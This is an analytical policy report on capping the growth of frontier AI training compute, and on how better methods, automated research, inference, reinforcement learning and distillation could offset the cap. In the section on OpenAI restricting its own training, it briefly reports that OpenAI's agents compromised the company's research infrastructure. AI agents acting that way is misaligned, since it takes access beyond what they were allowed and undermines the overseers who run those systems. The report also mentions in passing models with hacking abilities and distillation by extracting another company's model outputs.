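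The effect can be large. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, were released in September 2024 and scored about 7 points higher on Epoch AI's index than the version of GPT-4o released five weeks earlier. A year of 4.5-fold growth in compute would add 6 points. Heim and Koessler cite estimates from before these models that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Under a cap that let training compute double each year, it would take 2.3 years to grow 5-fold and 4.3 years to grow 20-fold.

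Under a cap on total training compute, the compute used for reinforcement learning can still grow faster than the total. Suppose a developer uses 80 units of compute for pre-training and 20 for reinforcement learning. If the cap lets the total double to 200 and pre-training stays at 80, reinforcement learning can grow sixfold in one year. This faster growth can last only until reinforcement learning takes up nearly the whole run, but for the first year or two it could raise capability by more than the pre-training formula predicts.

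### What could a regulator promise?

If every developer complied, an annual growth factor of 2 set in December 2026 would limit the largest training run three years later to eight times the compute of today's largest run. Unless methods improved, an ability that requires 100 times as much compute as today's largest run would not arrive before the middle of 2033.

The regulator could estimate a cap's effect on broad measures of capability but could not guarantee it. If training methods stayed fixed, doubling compute each year would probably add 2 to 3.3 points a year to Epoch AI's index, but that range comes from Llama models that are years old and far smaller than today's frontier models. A one-point rise in the index can also correspond to very different score gains on different benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, each benchmark has its own S-shaped curve, and where the curve is steep, a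 small rise in the index brings a large rise in the score.

Whatever growth factor the cap allowed, the regulator could not promise that a particular ability would stay out of reach until a particular year. CNAS cited the difficulty of predicting what new systems can do on specific tasks as a reason to build a regulatory framework early, and that difficulty remains despite better data on average scores. The regulator would still have to test each model for dangerous abilities.

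It might also take years to see whether the cap was working. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to models released up to June 2026, gives a 90 percent confidence range of 166 to 176 points for the next record-setting model if it is released on 1 January 2027. A cap that let training compute double each year would lower the score by only about 3 points in its first year, well within that range. The shortfall would take about three years to grow as wide as the range.

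A sudden acceleration would show up sooner, but false alarms would be common. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also indicated an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations that had none. Such a warning could give a regulator reason to question developers, but it would be poor grounds for cutting the growth factor automatically.

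The regulator would also need to choose one version of the index and keep it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) records that the index switched to a new statistical method on 4 November 2026, after the date of the trends used here. If the regulator compared scores from before and after such a switch, it could mistake the effect of the new method for a change in the pace of AI progress.

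## Would better algorithms and automated research outrun the cap?

A cap on training compute doesn't directly limit improvements in training methods, which can make up for much of the compute the cap rules out. If compute grows by a factor of g each year and better methods contribute a further factor of a, effective compute grows by a factor of g × a each year and takes log M / log(g × a) years to grow M-fold.

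Suppose a is 3. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold, and a hundredfold gain takes about 1.8 years. Under a cap of 1.58-fold a year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold, and the same gain takes about 3.0 years. The cap delays the gain by about 1.2 years, compared with about seven if methods did not improve. The table shows how the delay shrinks as a rises.

| Yearly gain from methods (a) | Years to a hundredfold gain, no cap (g = 4.5) | Delay with a cap of 2 | Delay with a cap of 1.58 |
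|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no improvement) | 3.1 | 3.6 years | 7.0 years |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.3 years | 0.5 years |

These figures assume that *a* stays the same with or without the cap. That may be wrong, and nobody knows *a* with any precision.

### How fast are methods improving?

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the main estimates and explains how researchers make them. The simplest method is to pick a level of performance, find models that reached it at different dates, and measure how fast the required compute fell. With so few models to compare, this can produce wildly inaccurate estimates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that to a full year gives an efficiency gain of 5¹², or more than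 200 million times.

The alternative is to fit a statistical model of compute, performance and release date to many AI models at once. This gives steadier answers but needs stronger assumptions. Anson Ho and colleagues, whose 2024 analysis is the source of the common figure of threefold a year, assumed that every laboratory's methods were equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

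Estimates also differ in what they cover. Most mainly reflect pre-training, because developers publish little about their post-training compute. Some include gains that a small model gets from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities for about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute, which looks like a very large efficiency gain if the estimate leaves out the teacher's compute. The value of a would be smaller under a cap that counted the teacher's compute, as Anthony Aguirre's method does, than under one that ignored it.

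Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI article, gives a personal best guess that better methods, including post-training, multiply effective compute tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index suggests a similar number. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year. In the Llama models, tenfold more compute adds 9 points on average, so a 14-point rise takes about 36-fold growth in effective compute. If training compute supplied 4.5-fold of this, methods supplied the other eightfold. Using individual Llama generations instead of the average gives estimates for methods from fourfold to 22-fold.

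Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in the index to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. An estimate of *a* based on earlier models is probably too low for today's models.

### Why falling prices are a poor measure of a

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

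Using 13 as the value of a in the formula would be a mistake, because part of the fall comes from hardware. If chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, hardware accounts for that much of the fall, and about 8.7-fold remains. The remainder partly reflects thinner profit margins, better software for serving users, and smaller models. A small model is cheap to run, but its developer may have trained it for much longer than usual or distilled it from a much larger one. The price of an answer can therefore fall while the compute used to create the model rises.

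Price trends also depend on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Falling prices are good evidence that methods are improving quickly, but they don't establish whether a is 3 or 10.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better methods may come from bigger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing improvements from small language models one at a time and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their combined effect was much smaller than the product of their individual gains.

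The exception was the change from the LSTM, the standard architecture for language models before 2017, to the Transformer, which almost all of them use now. The Transformer's advantage grew with the accuracy required. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the advantage of the first version of the Transformer is a factor of about 350. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct come to about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of those gains came from the change to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data.

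If this is right, part of a is growth in compute counted a second time. If a series of Transformers shared the same design and each was trained with more compute than the last, their efficiency compared with LSTMs would appear to improve by 63 percent a year without any new algorithm. A cap would slow that part of a along with the growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

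However, the extrapolation is long, because the models had at most 29 million parameters and their training runs were at least ten thousand times smaller than those of 2023. Few people have tried to get the best out of a large LSTM, so the gap may be overstated.

Better data may explain more of the recent gains than better model designs. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. The combined gain was only 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han think the design changes mattered mostly because they made much larger runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured in a small experiment. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, so neither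 figure transfers easily to a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pre-training in small runs | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1 | None |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks a model can complete | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 |
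| Ho (2026) | All training, personal best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The low figures come from controlled experiments on small models, and the high ones come from comparisons of real models. I think the comparisons of real models are the better guide to a frontier cap, if only because capability rose quickly in 2025 while the largest runs barely grew, so something other than the size of those runs must have produced the rise.

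### Does better research need more compute?

Developers find better methods partly by running experiments, and experiments use chips. The task-length forecast by Whitfill and colleagues rests on a model of this link, which has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the task length, C is the training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is the accumulated gain from better methods. In the first equation, task length depends only on effective compute. In the second, β is how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises, and λ is how much extra experiments help. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, A can grow steadily only if E keeps growing too. In the long run, the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E, measured on a logarithmic scale.

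Task length and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If the model is right, halving the growth rate of all research and training compute would therefore halve the growth rate of task length. With human researchers added to the model, the slowdown would be 45 percent instead of 50.

The main assumption is that experiments, rather than the people or AI systems that design them, limit the discovery of better methods. Whitfill and colleagues state that this rules out an acceleration driven by AI researchers alone. Historical data can't be used to determine whether the assumption is right, because compute, staff and budgets all grew together.

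They also assume that training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, which a cap on the largest run would deliberately prevent, but their equations can handle the two separately. Suppose λ/β is about 0.95, a figure they cite for OpenAI, and both kinds of compute would have grown 4.5-fold a year without a cap. Holding both to 1.58-fold growth would slow the growth of task length by 70 percent, compared with 36 percent if only training compute were held to that rate.

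So even in a model where compute is the bottleneck, capping the largest training run has only about half the effect of capping all compute. Most research compute lies outside a cap on the largest run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs in 2024. The total is also rising fast. Epoch AI reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

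### Are experiments a bottleneck when AI does the research?

An AI system that can do a researcher's job can be copied thousands of times, but its experiments still need chips, which can't be copied. If ideas are already plentiful and chips are scarce, thousands more researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", so researchers still need to run large tests. Gundlach and colleagues add that the most valuable ideas may look modest in a small test, and researchers could discard them without learning their value.

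The other side replies that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can predict some results, stop a failing run early and avoid wasting a week of computing on a bug. Some kinds of progress also take little compute to test. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han quote, notes that an automated researcher could test many improvements to training data by training small models on them. Data could still run short in other ways, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this would slow an acceleration without stopping it.

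Estimates of the bottleneck vary widely. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that the pace of AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and puts the AI Futures Project's figure at around eight. Anthropic's own estimate implies about forty. The gap matters a lot for a cap of 1.58, because doubling the speed at which methods improve would be enough to cancel the cap's effect. That doubling would raise a from 3 to 9, and effective compute would then grow 14-fold a year under the cap, slightly faster than the 13.5-fold it grew without one.

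Human work may also be a bottleneck. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do only some research tasks, and people must do the rest. With the model's chosen values, unlimited AI labor raises research output at most about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks. If it can do 90 percent, the limit is more than 300-fold.

### What the laboratories measured in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of AI research inside a developer. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day. Fortune (2026) notes that the heaviest users spent over ten times as much, which suggests that most of the staff had not yet learned to run many agents at once.

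Those figures measure effort, and effort is easier to increase than progress. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had grown considerably, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone. People still did nearly all the high-level planning, and they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove the others.

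The same report describes something close to a natural test of a cap. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers quickly moved about 85 percent of the freed computing power to other models.

More direct evidence on progress comes from Anthropic, where METR examined internal data and interviewed staff between August and October. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

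Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute at Anthropic used to grow 13.5-fold a year, and that its growth has since doubled on a logarithmic scale with no change in the growth of training compute. Under a cap of 1.58-fold annual growth in training compute, the company would still advance about 1.6 times as fast as it did without a cap before the speedup. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were only 1.3-fold, in which case the capped pace would be about 90 percent of the old one.

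### Can AI get more out of each experiment?

If experiments are the bottleneck, progress depends most on how much an AI researcher learns from each one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The AI under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI coding agent, the same in every attempt, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The study compared the results on each task with the best human attempt, drawn from 24 experts who worked with the same coding agent and budget.

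The best experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95 percent interval, 1.15 to 4.37). This kind of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

If the result held for all of a laboratory's research, it would be equivalent to multiplying experimental compute by as much as 2.3, or to between six and seven months of growth at 4.5-fold a year. The effect so far is smaller than the trend suggests, because a laboratory full of experts benefits only to the extent that an AI chooses experiments better than they do, and models passed the human level recently.

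There are good reasons not to extend the trend very far. The quality of the final results, rather than the computing needed to reach them, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the submitted solutions, and it found no truly new idea in any of them. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, so that models had to work out what counted as progress, efficiency fell by roughly half. Frontier research is more like those harder versions, and it runs on thousands of chips.

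### Could progress accelerate with no growth in training compute?

Cunningham and colleagues worked out the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating with training compute and human labor fixed. Under those conditions, even a cap that allowed no growth in the largest training run would not stop the acceleration.

Better methods produce better models, which make research more productive and so improve methods further. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether this loop can sustain itself. A 1 percent improvement in methods raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index by about 0.065 points. If research effort and methods grow in proportion, as they roughly have, each index point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent to produce another 1 percent improvement in methods. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity while its models rose 16 points,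 or about 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger.

That conclusion depends on *a*, which they set at threefold a year. With Ho's personal guess of tenfold and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, below the reported 9 percent. However, they estimated the effect of compute on the index using models from many different dates, so their estimate probably includes some of the gains from better methods. Using the lower Llama slope, with *a* still at 3, would raise the threshold to about 26 percent.

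Their calculation also leaves out AI's skill at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn included it and found that a fully automated laboratory could probably sustain the acceleration, if their trend carried over to frontier research. If people still accounted for a third of research spending, the laboratory could sustain it only under favorable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget. The evidence suggests that a self-sustaining acceleration is unlikely today, but it is not strong enough for a regulator to rely on for several years.

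### When would the cap bind?

How much a cap on the largest run delays progress depends mostly on how the cap affects *a*. The table uses a cap of 1.58 and a hundredfold gain in effective compute.

| What happens to methods | a under the cap | Years without the cap | Years with the cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They slow down as much as training compute does | 1.4 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 4.0 years |
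| Half of their gains depend on larger runs | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 2.2 years |
| They improve threefold a year regardless | 3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 years |
| AI researchers speed them up to 8.5-fold a year | 8.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 years |

The first row holds only if the cap also slows experiments, which a rule covering only the largest run wouldn't do. The second is plausible if the next important ideas, like the Transformer, help mainly at larger scale. The evidence from 2026 fits the last two rows better. My best estimate is a delay of six months to two years for a hundredfold gain, though a single major discovery that needed a huge run to exploit would make it longer.

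A cap would also limit some abilities more than others. If an ability depends on knowledge that a model learns only in very large pre-training runs, experiments on small models can't replace the missing compute. But a developer may be able to reach abilities that come from better training data, or from practice on problems a computer can check, without approaching the limit. OpenAI, for example, improved on GPT-4.5 with a smaller run.

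Lowering the growth factor can offset faster methods only up to a point. If methods improved tenfold a year, meeting a target of sixfold annual growth in effective compute would require shrinking the largest permitted run by 40 percent every year. A fixed ceiling on run size would delay a hundredfold gain in effective compute by less than ten months, because better methods alone would deliver it in two years.

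## Where would developers put the effort that the cap keeps out of larger training runs?

A developer that reaches the limit on its largest run still has its chips, researchers and customers. It can lawfully use the chips to let models work longer on each task, do more reinforcement learning within the permitted run, build small models that are cheap to serve, or train more models of the permitted size. Developers already do all of this. How much a cap would achieve depends partly on how well these uses substitute for larger training runs.

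### What happened when OpenAI restricted its own training

OpenAI's compute has already shifted in this way. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training environments and restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, and most of the Astra-class runs before 7 August were meant to test the new safety and security measures.

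On 7 August OpenAI restricted the Astra models because early evidence suggested that they might have critical hacking abilities. Within a week, researchers had moved most of the freed compute to other models. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning compute for those models rose by 17.2 percent. Its figures imply that the Astra models' share of all reinforcement learning compute fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2 percent.

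Compute use fell in July, when the restriction applied to infrastructure that many projects shared. In August it applied to one class of models, and researchers found other work for the chips within days. A cap on the largest run is more like the August restriction. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes that the compute "moved rather than stopped", which is a fair description of what happened to the chips. The restriction may still have had an effect, since an hour of training on another model may be worth much less than an hour on the best one, but OpenAI didn't measure the difference. A week is also too short to show what companies would do under a lasting cap, when they could plan their research around it.

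### More inference

Developers can use extra inference compute to have a model reason for longer, to generate many attempts and keep the best, or to run several copies in parallel. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a mode in which multiple agents reason about the same problem at once, which improves results without making the user wait much longer.

Estimates vary of how much extra inference it takes to match a larger training run. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), ten times as much inference can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. At those rates, matching a tenfold increase in pre-training would take 10 to 125 times as much inference.

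A newer estimate falls within that range. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared public test results for models of different sizes. To score 70 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The paper puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the two token counts are only 14-fold apart. Most of the training compute figures for closed models are also rough estimates.

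The rate depends heavily on the technique. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces estimates that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson made in 2023, before reasoning models existed. The table converts them to a common scale, assuming a constant rate over the whole range.

| Use of extra inference | Inference that replaces tenfold more training | Most training it can replace |
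|---|---|---|
| Searching through possible moves, mainly in games | 10-fold | 40-fold |
| Many attempts, when checking is expensive | 28-fold | 10-fold |
| Many attempts, when checking is cheap | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| More tokens on science questions (Ruiloba Portilla) | 14- to 25-fold | Unknown |

Making many attempts at a task helps most when a computer can recognize a success, as with a formal proof or a program that must pass a set of tests. Generating a thousand drafts of a legal opinion helps much less, because somebody has to find the good one. Unfortunately, some kinds of hacking are also easy to check, since an attacker usually knows whether a break-in worked.

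Extra inference eventually stopped improving scores in every release period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. Ord had worried that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times as much inference to match one trained with 10²⁷. This plateau makes that look unlikely for ordinary reasoning, but the analysis leaves out repeated attempts, the technique that can scale inference the furthest. The useful budget has also tended to grow over time. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

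More inference is a poor substitute for training compute on some of the hardest tasks. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in inference tokens, but on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more.

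Epoch AI's analysis can also be used to estimate how much compute the substitution would take. If a developer can replace a tenfold increase in training with a 25-fold increase in inference, it reaches a given level of performance with the least total compute by putting about 58 percent into training and 42 percent into inference. A cap forces the developer away from that split. The table shows what a capped developer would need to match the performance of an uncapped one whose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

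| Years under the cap | Extra inference per task, cap of 2 | Total compute, cap of 2 | Extra inference per task, cap of 1.58 | Total compute, cap of 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 4.3-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 2 | 9.7-fold | 4.2-fold | 19-fold | 7.9-fold |
| 3 | 30-fold | 13-fold | 81-fold | 34-fold |

Inference can therefore make up for the first year of a cap affordably. By the third year, the developer would be paying many times more for the same work and would be near or past the point where several of the techniques stop working. Developers might still have enough total capacity for the extra inference. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. If agent capacity kept growing at that rate for three years, it would grow 97-fold. Developers could then use 30 times as much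 inference on each task and still complete about three times as many tasks as today, compared with 97 times as many without the cap.

### More reinforcement learning

A cap that counts post-training covers reinforcement learning, but developers can still choose how much of a permitted run's compute to spend on it. How much they can gain by shifting more compute to reinforcement learning depends on how much they have already shifted.

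Few developers publish the share of compute they spend on post-training. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it built Grok 4. The highest public figure is for Composer 2.5, a specialized model from Cursor, which makes programming software. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and spent 85 percent of the compute budget on its own post-training, according to the newsletter *Model Drop*.

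In the earlier example, reinforcement learning could grow sixfold under a cap that let the whole run double because it started at only 20 percent of the run. Starting from 50 percent, it could grow threefold, and from 85 percent only about 2.2-fold, barely faster than the whole run. A developer with a split like Grok 4's has already used much of this room for growth.

The returns are disputed. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarizes Ord's estimate, based on OpenAI's published charts for o1, that a hundredfold increase in inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At those rates, a developer would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the same gain as from 100 times as much inference.

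The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a plausible reason for such low returns. Pre-training gives a model something to learn from at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens and then find out only whether its answer was right. Epoch AI is still cautious about the 10,000-fold figure, because the charts contain few points and OpenAI removed the numbers from their horizontal axes. Training methods have also probably improved since then. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, a better method got more than twice the gain from each increase in compute.

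*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-shaped curve fits the results better than the power laws researchers use for pre-training. Leaving out the model's starting score, the curve has the form

P = A / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

P is the share of problems the model solves, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that P approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model gets halfway to the ceiling, and B sets how steep the curve is. Beyond C_mid, each tenfold increase in compute adds less than the one before. If A is 70 percent and B is 0.5, for example, the model solves 35 percent of problems at C_mid, 53 percent with ten times as much compute, 64 percent with a hundred times and 68 percent with a thousand times.

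Microsoft AI and Meta report steadier progress. Microsoft AI (2026) says its training method is designed for sustained gains over many thousands of steps, with performance rising in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Meta reports the same pattern for Muse Spark. These straight lines can be part of an S-curve, because the middle of an S-curve looks almost straight. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both shapes as approximations of the same process. It also reports that curves fitted early in training predicted later results well for some kinds of problems and badly for others, so neither developers nor regulators can count on predicting where gains will level off.

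Reinforcement learning is also less general than pre-training. Cheng and colleagues used it to train two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other subjects one got better while the other got worse. Training often made a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts, probably because the model concentrated on fewer approaches. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches one model used per question fell from 3.2 before training to 2.7 after.

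The pattern reversed on BoxNet, a task the base model could rarely do. Training raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on the first attempt, and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024 attempts. So reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities, at least within a realistic number of tries. Better methods may also avoid some of the narrowing, since the experiments lasted only 200 training steps and Meta reports gains on its training problems for both single attempts and 16 attempts. Still, a developer that uses reinforcement learning in place of a bigger pre-training run would probably see uneven gains, largest in the subjects it trains on.

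Much of that gain also depends on inference. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer answers productively. The developer or its customers must then pay for those longer answers every time the model produces them.

### Smaller models and distillation

The compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so a developer that expects heavy use can train a smaller model on more data. This takes more compute during training but less for each token afterwards. The table shows how much extra training a smaller model needs to reach the same error, based on the 2024 fit of the Chinchilla formula.

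| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Cost per token to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 2.5 times | 1.3 times | Half |
| A third | 6.3 times | 2.1 times | A third |
| A quarter | 18 times | 4.5 times | A quarter |
| A fifth | 71 times | 14 times | A fifth |

If customers use four times as much compute over the model's lifetime as its training took, the version with a third of the parameters reduces total compute for training and use by about 30 percent. Shrinking the model much further doesn't make sense because the training compute it needs grows too quickly.

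This saving requires extra training compute, which the cap limits. If the cap lets training compute double each year, a developer at the limit has to wait about four months before it can train a half-size version of its best model to the same error, and more than two years for a quarter-size version. So the cap would make the most capable models more expensive to run than they would be without it.

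The developer could instead accept a slightly worse small model. With the same training compute, a model of half the recommended size has only about 3 percent more reducible error, and the developer can run it twice as often for the same money. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) finds that when a model will make many attempts at each problem, training a smaller model on more data uses the total budget better. Under a cap, small models are therefore useful mainly when the developer also runs more inference.

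Data may run short, however. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that web text grows by only 3 percent a year, while pre-training compute grows fourfold. Under a cap that let compute double each year, a developer that kept the recommended balance between model size and data would need about 1.4 times as many tokens each year, and one that also shrank its models would need more. Better training methods can get more out of the same data. In one test on mathematical text, the paper's methods made training 17.5 times as data-efficient as ordinary continued pre-training.

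Very small models have another weakness. Ruiloba Portilla cites research which found that models below a certain size never learn rare and complex tasks, however much data they see, because common tasks take up their limited capacity. If a dangerous ability is one of those rare tasks, training a very small model is a poor way to get it.

Distilling a larger model is a cheaper way to make a small one capable, and it also helps companies that are behind. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. But copied skills may be less robust. Epoch AI finds heavily distilled models more brittle and suspects that benchmarks overstate their abilities. Microsoft AI chose not to distill its reasoning model from other models because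 it considers distilled models harder to steer.

Ordinary distillation spreads existing capability without raising the frontier, because a developer must first train the larger model within the cap. Repeated distillation might raise it. A developer has a model use a lot of inference to produce better answers than it normally would, trains the model to give such answers directly, and repeats the process with the improved model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself, using search to choose better moves than its network would have picked alone, and trained the network to imitate the results. By the end, the network played at a professional level without search and far better than the best humans with search.

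Success is easy to judge in Go, which has a clear winner, but harder to judge in most of what people want from language models. In October 2025 Ord wrote that no laboratory had yet been seen to use the method successfully for language models. Ruiloba Portilla argues that falling inference costs have since met the preconditions for it, though it's impossible to tell from public data whether any company is using it. A cap would restrain the method only if it counted the inference that produces training data, as the European Commission's accounting rules do for private data.

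### More runs of the permitted size

Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu find that this was not unusual. The shares were 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

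Final runs take such a small share of spending on research compute that moving their budget elsewhere wouldn't add much. If OpenAI had abandoned its final runs in 2024 and spent the money on other research, that research would have had only about 11 percent more compute. At MiniMax the increase would have been about 29 percent. These figures are based on spending, and final runs usually get more operations per dollar than experiments do, so their share of actual computation is probably higher. The share at OpenAI may also have risen since 2024, given the size of GPT-6 Astra. Still, a company that already spends most of its research compute on experiments gains little from slightly more of them. The bigger concern is how much its experiments would achieve even without the extra compute.

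Specialized models are a more promising use of extra runs. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued pre-training an existing model to improve its knowledge of programming, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2 percent on Cursor's own benchmark, close to the 64.8 percent that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored at its highest setting. Under a cap, a developer could train one model for programming and another for biology, each at the limit, which would avoid some of the trade-offs between subjects that Cheng and colleagues found.

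Cursor doesn't seem to regard specialization as a full replacement for size, though. It is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

### How does substitution change the risk?

Abilities that depend on heavy inference spread more slowly at first. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a given level, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Anyone who steals the model's parameters or downloads them from an open release still has to pay for the computing. Researchers and governments might get to study a new ability while it is still too expensive for wide use.

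That protection is weakest against people who need a dangerous ability only once. Unlike a company serving millions of customers, someone seeking instructions for a biological weapon has only a few questions and could afford to use 1,000 times the normal inference on each.

The protection is also temporary. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs 30 times too much for ordinary use becomes affordable in about 18 months to two years. Some of the decline comes from better-trained models, and a cap would slow that part, but cheaper chips and more efficient software would keep reducing the cost.

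Timing is the most awkward difference for a regulator. A model that passed its safety tests in January can become more capable by June without further training, because its users can afford more inference or somebody has found a better way to organize a team of agents. A growth cap, however, is based on the assumption that the frontier moves when somebody finishes a new training run. Testers would have to examine each model with far more inference than customers normally use, and test it again when customers could afford more. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

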